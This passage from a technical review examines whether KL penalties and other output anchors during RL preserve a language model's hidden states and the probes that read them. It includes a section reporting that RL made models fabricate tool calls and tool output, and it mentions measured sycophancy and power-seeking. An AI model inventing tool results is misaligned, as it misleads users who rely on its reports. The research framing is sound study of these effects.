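| TAR with g always 1 | 38.5% | 58.7% | 0.476 |

Constant replay, which sets g to 1 for every stored answer, preserved about as much diversity as TAR but did not improve accuracy over GRPO. It kept the policy close to the original model throughout training, so the policy stayed diverse partly because it learned less.

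TAR's advantage in accuracy is less certain than it appears in the table. About half of its 3.3-point gain over GRPO in single attempts comes from AMC23, where TAR solved four more of the 40 questions. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, TAR solved 24.9% in one attempt and GRPO 24.8%, though TAR was 1.5 points better over eight attempts.

TAR had a clearer effect on the old solutions. A correct solution counted as forgotten if its total probability had fallen at least tenfold. By this measure, GRPO forgot many solutions, while TAR forgot 0 to 4%, even for solutions it had not stored and questions outside the training set. Long solutions cross this threshold easily. In a 300-token solution, an average fall of less than 1% in each token's probability is enough, so the policy may still be able to write a solution counted as forgotten.

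The protection also depends on which questions the original model could already answer. Before RL begins, TAR samples 960,000 answers to 7,500 training questions, but it has nothing to replay for questions the original model never answered correctly.

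## What matching outputs guarantee about the representation

KL penalties and replay both compare a model's outputs with earlier outputs or stored text. Neither compares the new hidden states with the old ones. If an anchor on the text worked perfectly, the model after RL would give every token its original probability in every context the anchor covers. Its hidden states could still differ from the old ones, but only in a limited way.

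### When two models give identical probabilities

Leaving out the constant b, the text head scores token y in context x by the inner product h(x)·w_y, where w_y is the token's row of W. Pick one token as a reference and call its row w₀. The softmax denominator cancels in a ratio of probabilities, so

ln(p(y)/p(reference)) = h(x)·(w_y − w₀)

If the original model (h, w) and the trained model (h′, w′) give identical probabilities, then for every token

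h(x)·(w_y − w₀) = h′(x)·(w′_y − w′₀)

For hidden states with d entries, choose d tokens and stack their differences w_y − w₀ as the rows of a square matrix L, with L′ for the trained model. The d equations become L·h(x) = L′·h′(x), and if L is invertible,

h(x) = A·h′(x), where A = L⁻¹L′

The same matrix A converts new hidden states into old ones in every context. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved this for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3.

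The proof needs a diversity condition. Some choice of d tokens must give linearly independent differences, and the hidden states must not all lie in a smaller subspace, which also makes A invertible. GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 tokens and its hidden states have 768 entries, so it has more than enough tokens to choose from.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) show in *All or None* that if the condition fails, equal probabilities determine only the components of the hidden state that affect the scores, again up to a linear map. The other components can change in any way, including nonlinearly.

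Freezing the text head would force the new hidden states to equal the old ones, because L and L′ would then be the same matrix and A would be the identity. The hidden states can change without changing the text only because the text head is trained together with the backbone.

### Why an old probe can fail when the text is unchanged

An invertible linear map preserves information but can move it to a different direction. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, and a probe with weights (1, 0) detects whether a sentence is in English. The text head has three tokens, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Training then rotates the hidden state and the text head's rows by 90 degrees, turning any vector (a, b) into (−b, a). The rows become (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, 0).

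| | English sentence | French sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state before | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Text scores before | 2, 1, 0 | −2, 1, 0 |
| Old probe before | 2 | −2 |
| Hidden state after | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Text scores after | 2, 1, 0 | −2, 1, 0 |
| Old probe after | −1 | −1 |
| Fresh probe after, weights (0, 1) | 2 | −2 |

The text scores are identical, so a KL penalty would be zero. But the old probe now gives −1 for both sentences, while a new probe separates them as well as the old one did before.

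Real transformers allow the same rotation. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, rotates the states passed between layers without changing the model's output. Each layer's input weights undo the rotation before the layer's nonlinear step, and its output weights reapply it afterwards. The normalization between layers doesn't interfere if it only divides a state by its size, as RMSNorm does. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which a rotation can change. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to convert a LayerNorm network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm before rotating it.

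### When the probabilities are only nearly identical

In practice, an anchor leaves some difference in the probabilities, and even a tiny KL divergence does not guarantee that the hidden states are almost a linear map of the old ones. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that for any positive KL divergence, however small, there are two models at least that close whose hidden states are far from linearly related.

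Their construction works in two dimensions. In the first model, four tokens have rows of length ρ that point east, north, west and south. Each hidden state has length 1 and points roughly towards the row of the token it predicts. In the second model, the west and south rows are swapped, and the hidden states that predict those two tokens move with them. Every hidden state keeps its angle to its own token's row, so both models predict the same tokens.

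No linear map can turn the first model's hidden states into the second's. West is minus east, so a linear map that leaves east unchanged must also leave west unchanged, but here the states that pointed west now point south.

The two models do disagree about unlikely tokens. Take a hidden state that predicts the east token but points 30 degrees towards south. In the first model, the south token comes second. After the swap, the west token takes its place. With long rows, the east token's probability is so close to 1 that the swap hardly matters to the KL divergence:

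| Row length ρ | KL divergence | Distance between the score vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 5.8 |
| 18 | 0.034 | 35 |
| 30 | 0.0007 | 58 |

Nielsen and colleagues also built pairs of models this way and compared their hidden states using the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if the two sets are linear transformations of each other and near 0 if they have no linear relation. As the row length rose from 3 to 18, the average KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation never exceeded 0.001.

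Training the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave a similar result. In one network, the hidden states for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in the other between those for automobiles and horses. The two test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), while the correlation was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so the example shows that equally good models can differ internally, but doesn't show this for models with nearly the same probabilities. The hidden states also had only two entries, which forced the ten classes into a ring.

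### A distance that does limit the change

The last column of the table above grows because it counts every token equally, however improbable. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use this distance to obtain the guarantee that KL lacks. Logits are the scores before the softmax. After shifting them so that they average zero in each context, the squared logit distance is

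D² = E‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

where u(x) is the vector of logits. If the original model satisfies the diversity condition on a vocabulary larger than d, then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(d·μ)

Here μ is the smallest variance of the original logits along any of the d directions in which they vary. If D² is 1% of d·μ, the correlation is at least 0.99. If the logits hardly vary in one of those directions, μ is tiny and the bound is of little use.

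A second bound limits the distance between the old hidden states and the best-matching linear map of the new ones, where the two text heads determine the map. This bound needs the stronger condition that every set of d + 1 tokens, not just one such set, gives independent differences.

Nielsen and colleagues also prove a bound for probes. If a linear probe can read a concept from the original hidden states, some linear probe can read it from the new ones, with error at most proportional to D². The new probe may have to differ from the old one. The rotated network in the earlier example has a logit distance of zero from the original, yet the old probe fails on it.

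A KL penalty can inherit these guarantees only if no token is too improbable. When both models give every token a probability of at least τ (and τ is below 1/3),

2·KL ≤ D² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ)·KL

If the least likely token has probability one in a billion, the factor on the right is about 1.7 trillion. A KL divergence of 0.007 per token, the ceiling in He and colleagues' draft-head runs, would then guarantee nothing useful. A better proof can't fix this, because the dependence on 1/τ is already optimal up to logarithmic terms.

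Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. They used images of 33 kinds of bird, with each image labelled with one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour. They trained students on the teacher's outputs for the kinds of bird, then fitted new linear probes to detect the attributes.

| Network | Kind of bird | Attribute, from a fresh probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
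|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

Guessing would give 3% on the attributes, so the KL student had lost almost all of that information, even though it named birds slightly better than its teacher. However, the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so part of their advantage may come from easier optimization.

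The researchers have not yet tested logit matching on language models. A language model's vocabulary contains many tokens that are implausible in any given context, and a logit anchor would hold all their scores in place. Some of those scores carry the structure that the probes depend on, but others may be noise.

### Which directions an anchor constrains

For a small movement Δ of the hidden state, with the text head unchanged, the KL divergence is approximately

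KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

H is the covariance of the text head's rows, with each row weighted by its token's current probability. If only two tokens, a and b, are plausible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, this reduces to

KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p)(Δ·(w_a − w_b))²

The penalty then constrains a single direction, the difference between the two rows, and it does so more weakly when the model's prediction is more certain. Changing the gap between the two scores by 1 adds about 0.125 nats to the penalty if p is 0.5, but only 0.005 if p is 0.99. Equal distances between hidden states can therefore produce very different penalties, a point that Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) develop in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*.

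In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions matter at earlier layers by tracing the effect of a small movement there through the rest of the network. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the effect, was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. In the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, it was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions. The calculation for the larger models considered only 50 directions, so it may have missed many directions with weak effects.

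These figures apply to one context at a time. Different contexts have different plausible tokens, so a penalty on varied prompts constrains more directions in total.

Anchoring a value head with frozen weights w adds a penalty on (w·Δ)², where Δ is the change in the hidden state. This constrains one more direction. In a context with two plausible tokens, the text penalty and the value anchor together constrain two of the 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1 8B. If the value head is trained too, the anchor constrains the hidden state even less, because the head's weights can adjust to offset Δ.

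A draft head constrains more directions, because it predicts several tokens and each position has its own plausible alternatives. But its target changes with the policy, so it encourages the backbone to keep whatever currently helps drafting, which may differ from what the hidden state contained before RL.

A frozen readout outside the training run is safe only if its weights lie in directions that the anchors constrain. In the earlier two-dimensional example, anchoring a scalar head changed the output of a third readout that RL without the anchor had left unchanged. If engineers know the readout's weights v, they can also penalize (v·Δ)². Otherwise, they can penalize ‖Δ‖², but this constrains every direction, including those in which the state must move to increase the reward.

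The theorems about equal probabilities and logit distance cover only the final hidden state, and extending them to earlier layers is an open problem. The action experts in robot models read keys and values from inside the backbone, so the theorems guarantee nothing about what these experts read, even if the model's text outputs are perfectly preserved.

### Possible changes and likely ones

Matching outputs can't rule out changes like the rotation and the token swap. But fine-tuning is unlikely to produce either, because it starts from a particular network and changes it in small steps.

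A loss that depends only on outputs stays constant when the hidden states and heads rotate together, so its gradient has no component along that rotation. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't push a network to rotate, although the Adam optimizer's rescaling and finite step sizes can introduce some rotation. The token swap is also hard to reach gradually in two dimensions, because a moving row would at some point have to point the same way as another, and the model would confuse the two tokens. With thousands of dimensions, the rows can move past each other without ever pointing the same way.

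Even networks trained separately often end up more alike than the KL theorem guarantees. Roeder and colleagues found that hidden states from different runs were closer to linear transformations of each other when the networks were larger and trained on more data. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues also found that wider networks were more similar to each other on a simple classification task. A model trained with RL has a further advantage because it started as an exact copy of the original.

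Even a small change in the hidden states can change a frozen readout's output, and the effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. The theorems give neither for a particular run, so engineers have to compare the network's hidden states before and after training.

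## Measured changes inside the network

Researchers have several ways to compare a network's hidden states before and after training. Each method fails to detect some kinds of change, so two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

### What each measure can detect

After training, researchers apply a probe fitted before training to test whether an existing readout still works, and fit a new probe to test whether the same information can still be read linearly. In the earlier rotation example, only the new probe worked.

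A probe tests for one property at a time. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how a whole set of inputs is arranged. If the rows of X and Y are two models' hidden states for the same inputs, with each column's average subtracted, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if training rotates all the hidden states together or multiplies them all by the same number.

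Nearest-neighbour overlap compares two models on a smaller scale. For each input, it lists the k most similar inputs in each model, then divides the number on both lists by the number on either. If three of five neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43.

Coordinate drift compares each entry of the hidden state with the same entry before training. A frozen head's output is affected only by movement along that head's weights.

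Circuit comparison looks at components instead of hidden states. Researchers swap the activations of individual attention heads to find out which ones affect an answer, then check whether the same ones matter after training. (Attention heads are parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They are unrelated to the output heads discussed so far.)

| Measure | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
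| Old probe | An existing readout that has stopped working | Changes to any other property |
| Fresh probe | Information that a linear readout can no longer find | Rotations that break existing readouts |
| CKA | Changes in the overall arrangement of inputs | Rotations, and changes in directions with little variance |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Changes in which inputs lie close together | Rotations, and movements of whole groups |
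| Coordinate drift | Any movement relative to the original axes | Whether the movement affects an output |
| Circuit comparison | Changes in which components produce an answer | Changes that affect only other readouts |

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Suppose 95% of the variance lies along one direction and 5% along another. If training removes all variation along the second, the CKA between the hidden states before and after training is still 0.9986, but a probe that reads that direction now performs at chance.

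CKA can also exaggerate a change. Suppose all the hidden states lie 0.5 units, in random directions, from a point that is 10 units from the origin. If training moves each state another 0.5 units in a random direction, the states have moved by only 5% of their length. But with many more inputs than dimensions, CKA falls to about 0.5, because it subtracts the average state, which removes everything the states have in common.

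### When CKA and coordinate drift disagree

*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven RL-trained models with the models they came from. To measure coordinate drift, the researchers calculated the rotation that best maps one model's hidden states onto the other's, and scored how little it mixes the entries. The score is 1 if each entry corresponds to a single entry in the other model. For hidden states with 1,536 entries, the size in the main comparison, a random rotation would score about 0.10.

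| Training | Coordinate score, hard mathematics | Coordinate score, general exam |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on a stronger model's answers | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Prolonged RL | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Six other RL runs | 0.44 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.00 |

After prolonged RL, the coordinate score on written solutions to hard mathematics problems was little better than for a random rotation, but CKA stayed high.

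The coordinate score probably overstates the change. The best rotation has to match every direction, including those in which the hidden states hardly vary, so small random changes in those directions can lower the score considerably while having almost no effect on CKA. Neither score measures the effect on a particular frozen head.

Chan and colleagues tested this more directly by fitting probes to the original models to identify the topics of news articles, then applying those probes to the trained models. The probes transferred better after RL than after supervised training. However, even prolonged RL largely preserved the coordinates on exam questions but not on mathematics solutions, and news articles are probably closer to the exam questions.

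### How little reinforcement learning changes the arrangement

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the trained models' hidden states with the original model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised training. They chose RL and supervised models with similar accuracy on the new task, so the difference doesn't simply reflect how much each had learned. The RL runs had no KL penalty, so that can't explain why their hidden states changed so little.

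The measure is a variant of CKA that uses only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. The published formula leaves out pairs that stop being neighbours, so a high score doesn't mean that most neighbours stayed the same.

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found even higher similarity when they studied RL after mid-training, a stage in which a pretrained model learns from a smaller, higher-quality mixture of text. CKA between each model before and after RL was above 0.998 across three models and three kinds of input.

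A network can change in important ways while CKA stays above 0.998. When mid-training had included science data, RL raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science exam, by 17 to 28 points. In the two-direction example, erasing 5% of the variance also left CKA above 0.998.

Runwal and colleagues also report that RL changed only about 5% of the weights, while mid-training changed more than 90%. Rounding may partly explain the small share for RL. Shenfeld and colleagues found similarly sparse updates when they stored weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is too coarse to register very small changes. When they used 32-bit numbers, the models performed the same but the updates were no longer sparse.

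Nearest-neighbour overlap shows more change than CKA does. In Chan and colleagues' comparison on mathematics, the overlap for five neighbours was 0.455 after prolonged RL, so a typical token kept about three of its five. For 50 neighbours, it was 0.577. After supervised training, the overlaps were only 0.052 and 0.132. The comparison controls for neither the starting point nor the amount learned, because the supervised model learned from a much stronger model's answers and the RL model started from that supervised model.

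They then turned several of the models into embedding models, which represent a text's meaning as a single vector, by retraining the whole network on pairs of related texts. Models that had undergone RL scored within 0.7 points of their counterparts without RL on every benchmark. In the supervised comparison, one benchmark score fell by 12 points. RL had evidently left the information needed for embeddings either intact or easy to relearn. But this is little evidence that a search index built from the old embeddings would still work, because the index would not be retrained.

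The overlap between neighbours did not recover during this retraining, and the paper calls the local change irreversible. That conclusion also needs a comparison between two embedding models trained from the same backbone with different random seeds. These would also differ in some of their neighbours, and their overlap would show how much of the difference RL had caused.

### When a reward leads a model to invent tools

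A model that reasons well about available tools may also write as if it had used tools it doesn't have. Yin, Sha and colleagues (*The Reasoning Trap*, 2025) tested this with requests, such as looking up the current time in a town, that each needed one of 296 tools. They withheld that tool and used another language model to judge whether the answer contained a made-up tool or made-up tool output.

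| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool available | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The percentages are the shares of answers with a hallucination. Most other tests would not have revealed the increase. After RL with written reasoning, the instruction-following score on IFEval fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%, and the score on a tool-use test rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase in hallucination to the reasoning step. But the model trained without that step also learned much less of the task, which could explain some of the difference.

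Training the original model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that involve no tools, also increased hallucination. CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics questions but fell below 0.75 in early and middle layers on requests with missing tools, a larger change that a check on the training task alone would have missed. This is the clearest evidence that RL's internal changes are not uniformly small.

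The lower CKA may not explain the hallucinations. In the model trained on tool tasks, CKA fell only to about 0.87 in the first few layers, both on ordinary tool tasks and on mathematics. The score may also be lower on the requests with missing tools because those requests are so alike. Many begin with an instruction to use a named tool, and CKA can exaggerate small changes when inputs are similar.

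Yin and colleagues used a KL penalty towards the original model during RL on tool tasks, but did not state its coefficient. The penalty did not prevent the hallucinations, possibly because it was applied only to prompts that came with the tools they required. It may still have reduced the hallucinations, since they did not compare against a run without it.

### Circuits and output divergence

A small output divergence does not guarantee that a network keeps its original circuit largely intact. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, first on correct answers and then with RL without a KL penalty. On tests of other skills, the RL model had a larger KL divergence from the original than the model trained only on correct answers, but its circuit was closer to the original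 and it forgot less.

To find each circuit, an optimization procedure selected a small set of attention heads that could change the answer when their activations were replaced with those from an altered question, such as one about a different molecule. The original model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 attention heads. The supervised model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the heads in the original circuit. The RL model's circuit had about 296 heads and included 68% of those in the original.

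Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because each circuit contains about half of all the attention heads. A random set of the same size would include 46% of the original circuit in the supervised case and 51% in the RL case. The supervised model's overlap was only slightly above its chance level. Finding the original model's circuit twice, with different random seeds, would show how high the overlap could reasonably be.

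RL may also not have "preserved" the circuit, since the RL model had already been through supervised training. If that training disrupted the circuit, RL must have restored part of it. The circuits were also for the science questions, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured forgetting on other skills. The study covers one model and gives no values for the divergences, so it shows that the two measures can rank models differently but can't establish how often this happens.

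### A KL penalty that reached hidden concepts

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether an output anchor affects a network's interior. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, then measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests and agreeing with whatever the user believes. On average, the measures changed by 4.96 percentage points after supervised training and 1.53 after RL.

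The comparison uses pairs of examples with opposite behaviour for seven concepts. For each concept, the distance between the average hidden states of the two groups in the trained model is divided by the same distance in the original model. A ratio below 1 means training has moved the groups closer together. Supervised training lowered the ratio for several concepts, particularly refusal, while RL left most of the ratios nearly unchanged.

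Adding a KL penalty to supervised training in two of the models reduced the average change in behaviour from 4.68 points to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 at coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The concepts also moved back towards their original separation. In a Qwen model trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 with a coefficient of 0.05 and 0.92 with stronger penalties.

The penalty compared the models' outputs only on the mathematics and programming examples used in training, but it also reduced a change in hidden states on harmful requests. So penalizing differences in outputs can limit changes to hidden states on inputs the penalty doesn't cover.

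This result has several limits. The penalty also pulls the model back towards its original behaviour on the new task, and a model that learns less would probably change less internally. Elcock and colleagues did not match the runs by how much they had learned, and they ran each configuration only once. A rotation also leaves the distance between two groups unchanged, so a refusal probe fitted before training could fail even at a ratio of 1.

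The experiment also doesn't show what a KL penalty does in RL, because every RL run used the same small coefficient of 0.005. On mathematics, the learning rate was four times as high for supervised training as for RL, which complicates the comparison between them. Joshi and colleagues' experiments showed how much the learning rate can affect forgetting.

Across models and checkpoints, changes in concept separation correlated with changes in behaviour, at 0.81 for refusal and −0.95 for preferring outcomes that increase the model's power. The sign depends on how each behaviour is scored. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so these correlations are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent points.

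During supervised training, some behaviours, such as agreeing with the user, moved away from their original level and then partly returned, while the hidden states kept moving further from where they started. This exception to the relation matters for anchors because a recovered output is not evidence of a recovered representation.

### Lost information and misaligned readouts

Refitting an old probe that fails can repair it if it is only misaligned, but not fully if the features have faded or come to overlap. Masip and colleagues drew this distinction.

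Overlap makes even the best new probe less accurate. Suppose two features correspond to vectors of length 1, separated by an angle θ. To read one without picking up the other, a probe needs weights at right angles to the second vector, with a length of at least 1/sin θ. This minimum is 1 at 90 degrees, 2 at 30 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees. The probe amplifies random noise in the hidden state by the same factor, so closely overlapping features can be hard to distinguish even when their vectors still point in different directions.

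In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked a network that first suppressed a skill and then lost the underlying representation. Their main experiments used supervised training on an artificial language whose sentences are generated by four levels of rules. At each level, every symbol can expand into any of six equivalent pairs of lower-level symbols. They trained a small transformer until it had learned the language, then continued training it on sentences that used only three of the six pairs.

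The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share fell from half to almost zero. But when one appeared in a sentence, the model still gave it nearly the same hidden state as the equivalent expansions that remained and used it to predict the next token. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

A steady gradient suppressed the deleted expansions, so the time this took was inversely proportional to the learning rate. Random variation between batches gradually damaged the representation. The resulting movements partly cancel, so the net distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, and the time to reach a given distance is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Reducing the rate to a third makes suppression take three times as long and the loss of the representation nine times as long.

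Another experiment changed the loss function so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already improbable enough. The share of deleted expansions settled at a low level, but the hidden states deteriorated as fast as before. This is close to what people fear from an output anchor, that text on the training task will stay stable while the underlying representation decays. Penalizing movement away from the original weights slowed the deterioration and could prevent it. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, could make it happen sooner.

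An eight-layer transformer trained on English and French, then on English alone, also lost the output before the internal distinction. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps of English-only training, but its hidden states stopped distinguishing coherent French sentences from shuffled ones only after about 100. The model recovered its French immediately if French text returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation between the two losses only in limited cases in code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

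RL on language models often uses learning rates of a few millionths, compared with one ten-thousandth in the artificial-language experiment. If the same rule applied, noise would take far longer to destroy a representation. A readout that failed after a short RL run would then more likely be out of alignment with the representation than reading one that had lost the information. This is a guess, because Luo and colleagues did not test RL, and RL gradients may be noisier.

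### Does an anchor only hide the change?

During RL, the hidden states changed little on most inputs, even without an output anchor. In the one set of experiments that varied the strength of a KL penalty, a stronger penalty also reduced internal change. An output anchor could in principle keep the text the same while the network's interior changes freely, but these measurements don't support that as a description of ordinary RL.

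The measurements do support a narrower concern, that an anchor can keep its own outputs steady without protecting a particular readout elsewhere. KL divergence could stay low and CKA high even if that readout were damaged. How serious this is depends on which readouts people rely on. A rotation of the embeddings could break a search index built from the old ones, but it wouldn't matter to anyone who can refit a probe.

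Changes in the hidden states can also affect some of the network's outputs. In the artificial language, the loss on sentences that combined deleted expansions with a normal continuation began to rise at the same time as the hidden states deteriorated. These sentences were not in the fine-tuning data, so evaluating the model only on that data would have missed this warning sign.

### The experiment that would decide it

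A decisive experiment would train copies of one model on the same RL task with and without an output anchor, then compare their internal changes at equal reward. Otherwise, an anchor could appear to protect the interior just by slowing learning. The anchored runs should include a KL penalty on the RL prompts and another on broader text, since the two cover different inputs.

Before training, researchers would fit probes for properties that neither the reward nor the anchor measures, such as the language of a text or whether a request is harmful. They would fit them at several layers, because the theorems about matching outputs cover only the last. After training, they would test the old probes on inputs outside the anchor's prompts and fit fresh ones to the new hidden states. For a probe that was 90% accurate before RL, the results might look like this:

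| Invented result | Old probe | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|
| RL without an anchor | 70% | 88% |
| RL with an anchor that protects the interior | 85% | 89% |
| RL with an anchor that hides the change | 70% | 88% |
| RL with an anchor that diverts the change | 60% | 88% |

In the last row, the anchor has pushed the change into directions that the old probe uses, as happened to the third readout in the earlier two-dimensional example. If the fresh probe also fell to 60%, the linear readout would have lost the information as well as its alignment. Several runs of each kind would be needed, because the random seed could cause differences of a few points.

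None of the studies above included this experiment. Elcock and colleagues came closest. They tested a range of KL penalties and took measurements on inputs the penalty did not cover, but they varied the penalty only in supervised training. Repeating their RL runs with coefficients from 0 to 0.5, and adding old and fresh probes at matched reward, would supply most of the missing evidence.
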